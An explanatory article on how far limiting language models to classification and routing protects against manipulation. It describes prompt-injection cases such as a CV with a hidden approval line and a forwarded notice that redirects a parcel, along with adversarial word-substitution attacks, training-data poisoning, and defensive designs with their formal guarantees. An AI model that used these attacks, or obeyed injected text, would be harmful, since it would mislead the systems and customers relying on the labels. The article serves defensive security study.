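# Does restricting language models to classification and routing resist manipulation?

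## What a classifier-only role is, and who might attack it

A language model in a classifier-only role reads text and returns a label, a route or a fixed set of fields. It cannot take actions or write free text to users. Ordinary program code acts on the result. Customer-service assistants, CV screens and filters for security alerts can all work this way. Developers like this role because it is easy to test and because they expect a model with so little freedom to be safer when it reads hostile text.

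Restricting a language model to classification and routing partly resists manipulation. It prevents hostile text from making the system do something its designers never planned. If the code cannot issue refunds, no wording will produce one. But the restriction does not make the label or the extracted values any more accurate. An attacker can still try to trigger the wrong action from the list, or the right one with someone else's order number. If this works, the code will run as it does for an honest request. The system's safety therefore depends on what each label triggers and what the code checks first.

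Sellers of such systems tend to stress the protection that does hold. Rasa makes software for building assistants in which a model interprets the request and fixed "flows" carry it out. Writing for the company in *Going Beyond the LLM Hype*, Nichol (2024) promised "a guarantee that users can't override your business logic through prompt injection". Rasa's white paper *Enterprise-Grade Security* adds that within defined flows "adversarial input loses its leverage". It also describes a caller who wants to delay a payment, not cancel it, and a transcription service that garbles this into a wish to do both. The white paper acknowledges that this difference can determine whether the system reschedules the payment or closes it. If the system closes it, the cancellation flow has run as its developers wrote it, with no business logic overridden, but on a wrong reading of the caller.

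### One message, from text to action

Take an online retailer whose assistant recognises five intents. An intent is the label that names what a message asks for, and here the list is order status, return, cancel order, change delivery address, and human agent. The assistant also fills two slots, which are named fields whose values come from the text: an order number and an address. A logged-in customer writes, "Order 48213 should go to 9 Mill Lane, not my old flat." The model turns this into a small record:

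```
intent:        change_delivery_address
order_number:  48213
address:       9 Mill Lane
```

The downstream code, an ordinary program that receives this record, looks up the function for the intent and passes it the two slot values. *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems* (Einolghozati, Mohit and colleagues, 2019) describes the same division of labour in an assistant for weather and alarms: the intent selects which API to call (which service the program contacts), and the slots supply the call's arguments. In a hybrid design like this, a model interprets language, and code decides what to do next and does it. Many developers add structured output, which forces the model's answer to fit a given format, such as one item from a list. This guarantees the format of the record, but not that the customer wanted an address changed.

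Retailers could write programs that handle the same record very differently. One program might look up order 48213, confirm that it belongs to the logged-in customer and has not shipped, and ask the customer to approve the new address. Another might write the address into the order without any of these checks. Code can also check the order number more thoroughly than the address. It can compare the number with the customer's own orders, so only a few values will pass. Customers often send parcels to offices, friends and new flats, so the program has no such list for addresses and cannot tell a thief's address from a legitimate one.

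A router is a classifier whose label decides which model, agent or piece of code handles a request. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) describes how current systems use intent classification this way, to select tools and models and to enforce guardrails and fallback policies. In *Neural Router*, Lovén, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out that "routing" can mean either choosing which language model should answer a query or classifying an intent to trigger a predefined action. The retailer's assistant does the latter, so a wrong label starts the wrong transaction. When a router chooses between models, a wrong label sends the query to one that may be too weak or too expensive for it.

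### Three ways to build the classifier

The retailer could train a small model for the task. Developers collect messages, label each with its correct intent, and adjust the model until it gives the right intent the highest score. The model has one output for each intent and no others. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU*, trained a small model, RoBERTa, on 75 intents and tested it on 75 others. It scored 0% because its final layer "can physically emit only" the labels it learned.

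Another way is to compare each message with stored example sentences. An encoder turns a sentence into a list of numbers, a vector, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. Sakalkar, Singh and Raskar (2026), in *KumbhDoot*, use this method in an assistant for pilgrims at the Kumbh Mela, a mass religious gathering in India. They store about 520 example queries in English, Hindi and Marathi, each with one of 26 intents. For a new query $q$ the program computes

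$$\hat{\imath} = \arg\max_i \, \langle \phi(q), e_i \rangle, \qquad \hat{y} = y_{\hat{\imath}}$$

where $\phi(q)$ is the vector of the query, $e_i$ the vector of stored example $i$, and $y_i$ that example's intent. The program finds the single closest stored sentence and copies its label. With 26 intents that leaves about 20 examples for each, and since one example settles each case, one wrongly labelled example captures every query that lands nearest to it.

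The retailer could also skip training and prompt a general language model. The developer writes an instruction that lists the five intents and asks for one of them, and the program appends the customer's message. Rodrigues and Vas compared this approach, using Claude Haiku 4.5, with the other two on two public collections of requests. ATIS consists of flight queries, and CLINC150 covers 150 intents in ten domains.

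| How Rodrigues and Vas built the classifier | Accuracy on ATIS | Accuracy on CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained for the task (RoBERTa) | 95.9% | 89.1% |
| Similarity to stored examples | 86.2% | 75.1% |
| General model, prompted, no examples | 84.1% | 88.5% |

The small model had a median response time of 2.4 milliseconds. The prompted model took 981 milliseconds and cost $0.25 per thousand requests. The prompted model scored lower on ATIS partly because it combined labels in plausible ways that the dataset does not use. Its prompt contained the label list and an output format, so asking a model to choose from a list does not guarantee that it will. The prompted model was much better at detecting requests that fit no intent, catching 85.6% of them against 58.1% for RoBERTa. This matters to the retailer because a classifier with five labels and no "none of these" option turns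 every message, including nonsense and hostile text, into one of five actions. These tests did not include an attacker, and accuracy on honest requests is a poor guide to behaviour under attack.

The main security difference between the three is their input. The trained classifier and the similarity search receive only the customer's message, while the prompted model receives the developer's instruction and the customer's message as one continuous text.

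### How an attacker changes the result

That shared input makes prompt injection possible, in which text placed in a model's input makes it follow an attacker's instruction instead of its assigned task. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define prompt injection by the fact that untrusted input is joined to a prompt written by a more trusted party. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example that closely fits the classifier-only role. A recruiter uses a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, and a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The model needs no tools for this attack, because the candidate wants only the verdict.

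An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, to make a classifier give the wrong label. It contains no instruction. Einolghozati and colleagues tested a model that labelled "When is dusk" correctly but "When is the sunset" wrongly, though both ask the same thing. Any of the three kinds of classifier can fail like this, because each has boundaries between labels, and a small change in wording can move an input across one.

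A label flip is a change in the predicted label that an attacker causes by altering the input at the time of use. Either sort of attack can produce one. Some attacks leave the label unchanged and alter a slot value instead. For example, the retailer's record can contain the correct intent, "change delivery address", but an address the customer never gave.

Label-flipping poisoning has a similar name but happens much earlier, during training. The attacker mislabels some training examples, and the model learns the errors. Afterwards the attacker doesn't need to alter any messages, because a customer's ordinary wording already produces the wrong intent. Vassilev and colleagues, like much of the security literature, call this "label flipping".

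These differences determine which defences can help. A filter that searches messages for hidden instructions won't catch an adversarial example, because the example contains none. A small trained classifier doesn't follow instructions, so an injected command is only additional text to it, though that text may still shift its scores. Inspecting incoming messages cannot repair a poisoned model.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the target's inner workings, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, since they need only the interface that everyone uses, and justify white-box tests as a way to measure the worst case. A retailer that fine-tunes a freely downloadable model faces attacks somewhere between the two, because an attacker can study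 the original model.

### Who writes the text

Untrusted text is any text an attacker may have written, which can include a user's messages. But a user who manipulates the assistant into picking a particular label is attacking it only if the label grants something that user should not have. For example, a customer might contrive an elaborate message that the assistant labels "cancel order", with the customer's own order number in the slot. That customer has only cancelled their own order, which they could have done by asking.

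Companies that pay for reports of security flaws make roughly the same distinction. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* lists prompt injections with no security impact on anyone but the attacker among the reports that typically earn no reward. Google (2023) accepts reports of injections into tools whose responses are used to make decisions that directly affect victims, but excludes false or offensive content that users produce in their own sessions.

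The exception arises when choosing a label also grants a permission. Suppose the retailer reserves human agents for premium customers and enforces this by telling the model to choose "human agent" only for them. A non-premium customer who manipulates the model into choosing that label gains access to a human agent. Rasa's documentation, *Thinking CALMly*, uses this example and advises developers to enforce the rule in code that hides the live-agent option from non-premium conversations, so the model cannot grant access.

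A third-party attacker is harder to deal with. Suppose a customer forwards a delivery notice to the retailer's assistant and asks where the parcel is. The model reads the stranger's notice along with the customer's question, and the code acts with the customer's authority. If the notice gets the model to choose the label "change delivery address" instead of "order status", and supplies the new address, the stranger has redirected a parcel through an account they cannot log in to. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish this indirect prompt injection from the direct kind because a third party mounts it and the user is often the victim. David C describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that someone without them can exploit. He passes on a rule of thumb that when a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's. The sender of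 a delivery notice has no right to change addresses, so the assistant should not be able to change one when it processes a message containing the notice.

A third party who manipulates a classifier sometimes gains little. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discuss a model that reads files one at a time and answers only whether each is an invoice. A malicious file can get itself marked as an invoice, but its author could have got the same result by submitting a real invoice. This argument holds only where the attacker could get the same label honestly. Thacker (2025), in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, argues that the flaw is usually in the application around the model, but makes an exception for a model that reviews security logs and raises alerts. Intruders' activity is recorded in those logs, so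 they write part of what the model reads. If their text makes the model miss a real threat, the missed alert is itself the harm, and Thacker sees no remedy except having a person review everything.

The remaining attacker tampers with the training data. A retailer that retrains its classifier on last month's conversations lets customers write part of the training set. They control the wording, and also the labels if the retailer takes those from customers' clicks or corrections. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same weakness in detectors that guard industrial control systems. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from daily operation, so an attacker can feed in false sensor signals until the detector treats a real attack as normal. If the classifier uses similarity search, the attacker needs to get an example into the stored set. A retailer that only prompts a general model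 has no training set to protect, but it depends on the data its supplier used.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal proofs and design arguments can show what the code permits, for example that no text can add a sixth action to the retailer's five. Some cover designs that split the work between a privileged model, which chooses actions and never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but cannot act. None of them shows that "cancel order" was the right label for a given message. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that exist for some cryptographic methods.

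Researchers usually measure how well the label resists manipulation by reporting an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal as the study defines it. A study that counts any wrong label will report a higher rate than one that counts only the label the attacker wanted. The choice of test sentences matters as much. Einolghozati and colleagues measured 87.1% accuracy on ordinary requests and an average of 29.2% on reworded ones, but they had kept only rewordings that changed the predicted intent. The lower figure therefore describes sentences chosen for being hard, and doesn't measure the error rate on everyday paraphrases or an attacker's odds of success. Low attack success rates also call for caution. Vassilev and colleagues observe that new defences often look powerful until someone tries an attack their inventors had not foreseen. An experiment that checks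 only the label also doesn't measure harm, which depends on what the surrounding code does with that label.

Reports from systems in use show that an attack worked against a real product, with whatever checks its developers had put around the model. They cannot show how often attacks succeed, because nobody counts the attempts, and they probably miss many successes. An attack that flips a label leaves a cancelled order in the retailer's log, where it looks like any other cancellation. Bounty rules also give researchers little reason to report flipping a label in their own session if it harms nobody else.

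## What design arguments and formal proofs guarantee

The strongest argument for a classifier-only role assumes that an attacker can control the model. Protection comes from the ordinary code around the model, which limits what a compromised model can trigger. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose the rule that once a model has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can give reliable guarantees, so they describe six narrower designs, three of which resemble the classifier-only role.

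### Three designs that limit what hostile text can reach

In the action-selector design, the model reads a request and picks from a list of actions that the developer wrote in advance. A program runs the chosen action, and the result never goes back to the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare the model to a "switch" statement, which makes a program jump to one of several listed branches. An action, such as a database query, can also have blanks for the model to fill. The retailer's assistant from the previous section works this way, with blanks for an order number and an address.

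"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" calls the action-selector design "immune" to prompt injection because the model never sees the results of its actions. An ordinary agent looks something up, reads the result and decides what to do next, so an instruction hidden in the result can steer the next step. An action selector makes its choice before the program fetches anything, so hostile text in the result can't change that choice.

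This immunity doesn't extend to the user's request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that the user's message can still contain an injection, either because the user is malicious or because the user pasted in text from an attacker's website. The retailer's customer could introduce one the same way by forwarding a stranger's delivery notice, since the model reads the notice before it chooses an action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest deleting the user's message from the model's input before the model writes a reply. This protects the reply but not the choice of action, which the model has already made.

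The map-reduce design suits jobs that involve reading many untrusted documents. Suppose an assistant has to find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to the accounting department. If one model reads every file and can also send email, a single hostile file can contain instructions to read other files and send them to the attacker. Under map-reduce, the program starts a separate model for each file. Each model reads only that file, has no tools and returns only true or false. The program then gathers the files marked true, and another model writes and sends the email.

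A hostile file can no longer affect how any other file is classified. It can only get itself marked as an invoice, the limited gain discussed earlier. The last step also needs protection, because a model that opened the gathered files would be exposed to the hostile text again. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that the developer either do this step without a model, using an operation that tolerates some tampered inputs, or check what the first models return and accept only a safe format, such as a number.

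*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) generalises this by proposing a split between a privileged model that acts and a quarantined model that reads. Suppose a task requires an email address from an untrusted document. The privileged model prompts the quarantined model to find the address, and an ordinary program stores the answer under a name such as `$VAR1`. The privileged model receives only the name. It can instruct the program to send a message to `$VAR1`, and the program fills in the real address just before sending.

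No text from the document reaches the planning model. But the program will send the message to whatever address the quarantined model returned, and the document's author may have influenced that address. Willison wrote in April 2025 that CaMeL, a newer system from Google DeepMind, addresses a flaw in the dual-model pattern. CaMeL turns the user's request into a short program and checks at each step that data goes only where it should.

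### Why a number cannot carry an instruction

Hiding every answer from the privileged model makes some tasks impossible. An agent that fixes software bugs, for example, has to know roughly what the bug report is about, or it must guess among thousands of files. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) therefore let the quarantined model pass some answers to the privileged one, but only integers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and items from a fixed list. They reason that a command needs some free text. An attacker who controls the quarantined model can make it return 7 instead of 3, but the number contains no instruction for the privileged model to follow.

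This argument also supports the classifier-only role, in which a label is an item from a fixed list. It comes with conditions:

- The developer must write the list and vet every item, so that the attacker can select a string but never compose one.
- Arrays must be short, because a long series of numbers could spell out text in a code that the receiving model might decode.
- The system must enforce the format, which Jacob and colleagues do with structured output.

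Any free text the task requires, such as the description of a meeting, travels in a variable that the privileged model cannot read.

Their shopping agent needs little information from customer reviews, which are untrusted. The quarantined model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged model receives the median of each score and the number of reviews. A single planted review can shift a median only to a neighbouring value in the ranking, but someone who writes most of the reviews can set it. None of the injections that Jacob and colleagues tried against this design and two others succeeded.

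The limit on arrays shows that a rule based on type alone is not enough. A single integer of unlimited length could hold as much coded text as a long array, so developers should also set a range, as the shopping agent does. Short strings are harder to judge. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could safely read descriptions of outside software if they followed a strict format, with function names of at most 30 characters. Willison doubted this in a June 2025 commentary, because a name that short could still read like an order to delete files.

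### Counting the attacker's choices

Information theory gives a way to compare these outputs. If code accepts only $n$ different values, an attacker with full control of the model can choose among $n$ outcomes, which amounts to at most

$$\log_2 n \text{ bits}$$

of influence per call. One bit is a single yes-or-no choice.

| What the model may return | Possible values | Attacker's influence per call, at most |
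|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of the retailer's five intents | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| One of a customer's eight open orders | 8 | 3 bits |
| Two review scores from 0 to 10 | 121 | 6.9 bits |
| Any ten-digit order number | 10¹⁰ | 33.2 bits |
| A 30-character name of letters, digits and underscores | 63³⁰ | 179 bits |

The attacker has far less influence over the intent than over the order number in the same record. The table also shows that if the program accepts only the customer's own eight open orders, the attacker's influence over the order number falls from 33 bits to 3, with no change to the model.

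These limits apply to a single call. Fifteen intents in a row can carry as much information as one ten-digit number, which matters if a later component combines them. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a similar build-up in CaMeL, except that secrets leak out instead of instructions getting in. Whether CaMeL's security policy blocks a run can reveal one bit of secret data. A loop outside the protected part of the system retries failed runs, so an attacker can extract an entire secret one bit at a time.

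A small number of bits also says little about the size of the harm. Let $Y$ be the set of outputs the code accepts, and $H(y)$ the harm done if the code acts on output $y$ when it should not. An attacker who controls the model can cause

$$\max_{y \in Y} H(y).$$

The number of items in $Y$ does not appear in this expression, so shortening the list from fifty labels to two helps only if it removes the dangerous ones. A model that answers yes or no to "approve this refund?" lets an attacker control one bit, which may be worth thousands of pounds. An unconstrained order number lets the attacker control 33 bits, but these are nearly worthless to a thief if the code only displays the delivery status of the logged-in customer's own orders.

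### Possible actions and right actions

Proponents of these designs largely accept that limiting a model's possible actions does not ensure that it chooses the correct one. Jacob and colleagues leave attacks that mislead a model with false input out of their threat model, reasoning that such attacks do not change the model's task even when they cause harm. They also list deception as a limit of their method, since an attacker could mislead the quarantined model into passing on irrelevant information. By their definition, a stranger whose text gets a message labelled "change delivery address" may not have carried out a prompt injection, even though the parcel goes to the wrong house, provided the model was still performing its labelling task.

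In the June 2025 commentary, Willison writes that any exposure to potentially malicious text "entirely taints the output", and that developers should assume whoever supplied the text has complete control over what happens next. For a classifier, this means assuming that the attacker chose the label. This view is compatible with the type argument. The fixed list limits the attacker's options, and Willison's rule assumes that the attacker can get any of them. Developers can therefore test a design by asking what would happen if an attacker had picked each label.

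This is a worst-case assumption, and it doesn't indicate how often an attacker would get the label they want. A developer who follows it may add checks that honest customers find tiresome. But the design arguments don't justify a milder assumption, because their strength is that they don't depend on how the model behaves.

### Tracking where a value came from

In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried to formalize these arguments. One approach, information-flow control, tags every piece of data by whether it is trusted and whether it is secret. Anything computed from untrusted data is also tagged as untrusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a planner built on this principle. Before FIDES runs a tool with real consequences, it checks the tags against a policy, which can block the call if untrusted text influenced the decision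 to make it.

Applied strictly, this rule would prevent a classifier-only system from triggering anything of consequence, because any label a model derives from an email is untrusted. Costa and colleagues allow exceptions by adding the data's type to its tag. They rank types by how much information each can hold, with Booleans at the bottom, fixed lists above them and free text at the top. A policy may then let an untrusted Boolean trigger an action, since it carries at most one bit of influence from the untrusted text.

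In one example, a user asks an assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and, if it finds one, to create the calendar event. A quarantined model reports only whether there is a request. If there is, the planner has the quarantined model extract the details into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading. The emails cannot make the planner do anything except create an event or stop, but they can still determine the event's date, time and participants.

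Costa and colleagues concede that the Boolean technically breaks their strict rule. They justify the exception by judging, without proof, that a Boolean on its own is unlikely to lead to an injection. They also excluded structured output from their experiments because most tasks in their benchmark did not need it. With policies switched on, no real attack in the benchmark succeeded, but that result doesn't test the exception. Microsoft (2026) has since released FIDES as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework.

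Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. If two data stores differ only in their secret parts, and the planner takes the same sequence of steps on both, the results must look identical to an outsider. The proof does not cover what an outsider can infer from which steps the planner took. This gap matters for a router, because its only output is a choice of what happens next. The proof also does not cover accuracy. In one of their examples, an email causes the quarantined model to return an empty summary, which the planner then sends on as if it were correct.

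### Declaring a value trusted

Garby and colleagues prove a stronger property for a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, and have checked the proofs with the proof assistant Lean. Take two runs whose inputs differ only in their untrusted text. Whatever the program tags as trusted must come out with the same probabilities in both runs, apart from differences in how often a run fails to finish. If $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the two distributions of trusted output, and $\mathrm{div}$ is the probability of not finishing, the distance between them satisfies

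$$\Delta(\mu, \nu) \le \frac{\mathrm{div}(\mu) + \mathrm{div}(\nu)}{2}.$$

When every run finishes, the right-hand side is zero, so untrusted text has no influence on trusted output. This holds for every program in the language, including programs that generate and run new code.

No useful classifier can satisfy this for its own label, because the label must depend on the text. LLMbda therefore includes a command, `endorse`, that lets a program declare an untrusted value trusted. In one example, a quarantined model sorts an email into one of a few categories, and the program endorses the category so that it can appear in the subject line of a reply. If the list of $n$ categories is fixed in advance, the attacker can move at most $\log_2 n$ bits across the boundary. Garby and colleagues show how to enforce such a list in code but leave a formal proof of the bound to future work. They have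 proved that `endorse` cannot expose secrets, however a program uses it, but using it gives up the guarantee about untrusted influence, which is the one that matters for a wrong label.

This scheme works poorly for slot values. To pay a bill, the banking agent of Garby and colleagues must endorse an account number and an amount that it reads from an untrusted file. Neither comes from a short list, so no small bound applies. In their view, the user's instruction justifies trusting these values, because someone who says "pay the bill in this file" has chosen to rely on the file. In 1,296 test runs under attack, only two attacks succeeded, and both exploited this trust by replacing the file's contents with a malicious payment request. Forbidding endorsement stopped the attack, but it also made the task impossible when the file was genuine.

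Several endorsements in a row create a further problem. LLMbda ignores an endorsement if untrusted data led the program to it, which prevents hostile text from triggering its own endorsement. But an earlier endorsement may already have removed the tag that marks the data as untrusted. Suppose the retailer's program endorses a one-bit answer to "is this document a change-of-address form?" and, when the answer is yes, endorses the address the document contains. Endorsing that one bit allows the second endorsement to take effect, so the program trusts both the answer and the address, which can be any length.

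Garby and colleagues propose a safeguard in which every endorsed value keeps a mark and the program blocks marked values from being endorsed again, so no value can pass through the boundary twice. They have not yet found a precise mathematical statement of what the safeguard guarantees. The practical lesson for developers is to add up the influence along the whole path from text to action, because counting bits at a single step can be badly misleading.

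### Comparing an attacked agent with an obedient one

Tags record where a value came from, but a useful system has to act on some untrusted values. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proposes judging such a system against a reference agent. The reference agent follows the same plan under the same controls, but its model reads untrusted text only as data, never as instructions. An attack counts only if it achieves something that no input could achieve against the reference agent. Dongol notes that in the dual-model design, an injection can only corrupt an answer, and the proofs assume the attacker can choose that answer freely.

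That work deals with leaks of private data. A companion work, *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026), extends the comparison to actions, with proofs checked in the proof assistant Isabelle. Dongol represents each run as an ordered list of trusted inputs and effects, such as payments and messages sent. A system has what Dongol calls relative integrity if, whenever untrusted text changes that list, the reference can produce the changed list from the same trusted inputs, though it may read different untrusted text.

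One of Dongol's examples is an agent whose user asks it to pay an invoice that arrived by email. If the agent follows an instruction in the invoice to change the payee to the attacker, relative integrity still holds, because the attacker could have written their own name in the payee field and the reference would have paid them too. If the agent follows an instruction in the invoice to make an additional payment, relative integrity fails, because no invoice makes the reference pay twice.

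This makes precise the earlier argument about the file that gets itself marked as an invoice, and shows that both assume the attacker writes the whole document. Someone who can only add a comment to another company's invoice has no access to the payee field, so a model that obeyed the comment would give them a new power. The verdict also depends on the plan. If the retailer's plan lets a forwarded notice decide the intent, an honestly worded notice could redirect a parcel under the reference as well. Dongol would attribute that fault to the plan, and it would remain until someone changed the plan.

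The same method can test common safeguards. In a banking task taken from a public benchmark, a bill contains an injected instruction to pay the attacker as well. One remedy is to withdraw the payment tool as soon as the agent reads untrusted text, but then the agent cannot pay the legitimate bill either. Another is a list of approved payees, checked in code. Dongol proves that the list stops every injected payment to an account that is not on it. It does not stop an injection that makes the agent pay an approved biller a second time, because the code checks only who receives the money, not whether the user has already paid.

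An injection can still succeed when the number of calls is limited. Dongol's catalogue of small agents includes one that may send only a single message, and an injection uses up that message before the agent can send the planned one. Restricting the model to classification resists this attack better because the model cannot add a call. But if the retailer's code issues a refund every time the label "refund" appears, two messages with that label will produce two refunds unless the code keeps a record of refunds.

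In Dongol's support desk, a program holds a customer's credential and order details. It shows a quarantined model the credential and an incoming email, and the model returns a single bit, yes or no, for whether the email contains the credential. If the answer is yes, the program sends the order details. An attacker who does not know the credential writes an email that gets the model to answer yes, and the same email works for every customer.

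This design passes the tests for leaks and for actions when Dongol applies them separately. The reference also reveals whether a guessed credential is correct and sends order details to a customer who quotes the right one. The design fails a stricter test, relative robustness, which requires the same reference runs to account for both the leak and the actions. Dongol proves that the desk passes this test exactly when the model never accepts the same email for two different valid credentials. Recorded attacks from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players guard accounts with prompts, suggest that this is hard to ensure. One 18-character input opened 43 accounts that had 36 different access codes between them, though Dongol picked those accounts because the input worked on them.

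The fix is to have the model copy out whatever credential the email contains and let ordinary code compare it with the record. This makes the system safer even though the model's output grows from one bit to a whole string, because code can check the credential directly instead of relying on a yes-or-no answer it can't verify.

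## Experiments on classifiers trained for the task

The designs described so far limit the damage from a wrong label but do not make one less likely. An attacker can manipulate even a small model trained for the task, although it follows no instructions. In many experiments, changing a few words was enough to change the model's answer.

### How a small change crosses a boundary

A trained classifier scores every label and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose a customer writes to the retailer about a parcel, and the model gives "order status" 0.52 and "change delivery address" 0.48. The program receives "order status". Changing one word of the message might shift the scores by 0.03, to 0.49 and 0.51, and the program would then receive "change delivery address" and take a different action. The record would not show how close the decision was. The inputs at which the top two scores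 tie form the decision boundary. A message that scores 0.97 against 0.01 is far from this boundary, so the same shift would not change its label.

A classifier can label its training examples correctly by relying on single words that happen to accompany a label, so the boundary it learns between labels may not be where the meaning changes. Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021), in *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, found this in a model trained on flight queries. The model had linked "flight" to one intent and "plane" to another, so replacing "flight" with "plane" changed the predicted intent even where both words meant the same thing.

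Intents that share vocabulary are the easiest to confuse. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) examined which words mattered most for each intent in Banking77, a collection of banking requests. A small model made most of its errors among intents whose important words overlapped. The retailer's intents have this problem too, since customers will use the word "order" to ask about, cancel or redirect one.

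### Changing words in the input

In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) attacked three kinds of classifier on five tasks, such as spotting propaganda and checking facts. The classifiers were a BiLSTM (an older type of network that reads text in both directions), BERT and RoBERTa. The RoBERTa model had undergone adversarial training, which adds attacked examples with their correct labels to the training data. The attack program, which could replace or delete words, changed the label in 97% of attempts.

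Adversarial training helped mainly against older attacks. On propaganda, the 2020 attack BERT-ATTACK succeeded 70% of the time against BERT and 32% against the adversarially trained RoBERTa. The newer BeamAttack succeeded 98% of the time against BERT and 97% against RoBERTa. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, but the results fit the earlier warning from Vassilev and colleagues about new defences. BeamAttack did need more queries against RoBERTa, averaging about 10,300 per propaganda text, compared with 1,400 against BERT.

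One changed word was the most common number of changes in the successful examples Fazla and colleagues report, but it was probably not enough in most cases. They write that the majority needed only one changed word, but their counts imply about 36%. They report 2,130 single-word substitutions that make up 90.48% of all such substitutions, which gives a total of about 2,350 out of 6,503 successes. That total may leave out single-word deletions.

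These success rates do not apply directly to the retailer. Each task had only two labels, so any change of label gave the attacker the one they wanted. Getting one particular intent out of five is harder. BeamAttack also uses the model's probabilities to guide its search. The retailer's assistant does not have to reveal these, although an attacker might practise on a similar model that does.

Many of the altered texts also lost their original meaning. People who checked a sample judged that only 7% kept it, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The sample came entirely from the fact-checking task, and 96% of it targeted the adversarially trained model. Fazla and colleagues suggest that the program sometimes inserted opposites because it chose words that fitted the surrounding sentence without checking that they meant the same as the originals.

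If a rewritten message actually asks to cancel an order, "cancel order" is the right label, and counting it as a successful attack overstates the model's weakness. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that checking whether the original label still applied substantially reduced measured attack success. Nonsensical text can still be a real attack, because it can trigger an action, and a third party who hides it in a document may not care how it reads if no person will see it.

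Some attacks preserve meaning fairly well. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) gives an example in which its attack altered a news item by replacing two words with others close in meaning. The basic weakness has been known for years. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) found that attacks from 2019 and 2020 cut one undefended network's accuracy on film reviews from 89.7% to 0.6% and 1.4%. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) credits Jin and colleagues with showing that models based on BERT were vulnerable too. Trained routers have the same kind of decision boundary, which attackers have also exploited.

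### Adding text to the input

An attacker can also add new words without changing the original ones. Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JevBreak* on seven decision models, which choose from a list of answers supplied by the caller and return a probability for each. One of them, GLiNER2.5, is a compact encoder-based classifier, so it is the closest of the seven to the small trained model discussed here. Birur and colleagues took 240 examples from 16 tasks and tried to force each wrong answer in turn. They counted only the examples that a model had answered correctly before the attack.

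| Model | Accuracy without attack | Chosen wrong answer, fixed additions | Chosen wrong answer, tailored additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV 1.14, the most resistant | 99.2% | 6.3% | 31.6% |
| GLiNER2.5, the least resistant | 65.0% | 33.1% | 99.4% |

The fixed additions used the same few templates for every document, while the tailored ones took account of the document and the model's earlier responses. GLiNER2.5 cannot write a reply or carry out a task, yet added text shifted its output more than that of any other model. The classifier probably treats text that names an answer as evidence for that answer, whether or not the text is phrased as a command. If so, being unable to follow instructions offers little protection against manipulation.

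GLiNER2.5 gets a third of the examples wrong, so many of its other decisions are probably close to a boundary, which makes the comparison less clear. It also receives its list of answers at the time of use, while the retailer's classifier has five fixed outputs. The added text often stated the desired answer openly, so the attack suits systems whose inputs nobody reads.

Accuracy did not predict resistance among the better models either. Two models with accuracies of 95.0% and 95.4% gave the attacker's chosen answer in 88.2% and 69.1% of attempts, respectively. Developers also can't rely on sending only uncertain decisions to a person. In one example, added text made two versions of JEV classify a real leaked credential as a harmless placeholder, with probabilities of 0.84 and 0.80. A system that accepted any answer with a probability above 0.75 would have dismissed the warning in both cases.

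### Tests on intents and slots

Few researchers have attacked systems that extract both an intent and slot values. Einolghozati and colleagues found that their Facebook model's accuracy fell from 87.1% to 29.2% on rewordings chosen for being hard. A request counted as correct only if the model got the intent and every slot right. The researchers produced most of the rewordings by translating requests into Czech or Spanish and back. People then removed the meaningless ones and relabelled the rest.

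They then tried to reduce these errors. Adding back-translated requests to the training data raised accuracy on the difficult set to 40.3% and lowered it on ordinary requests by 0.7 points. Penalising the model for scoring a sentence and its paraphrase differently raised accuracy on the difficult set to 41.3%, but ordinary accuracy fell to 83.6%. The best defence therefore recovered about a fifth of the loss. Even that may overstate the improvement, because the test set consists of sentences the original model misclassified and so leaves out some new mistakes that a retrained model makes. Combining five separately trained models gave only 31.2% accuracy on the difficult set, which suggests that most of the errors were not due to chance in one training run.

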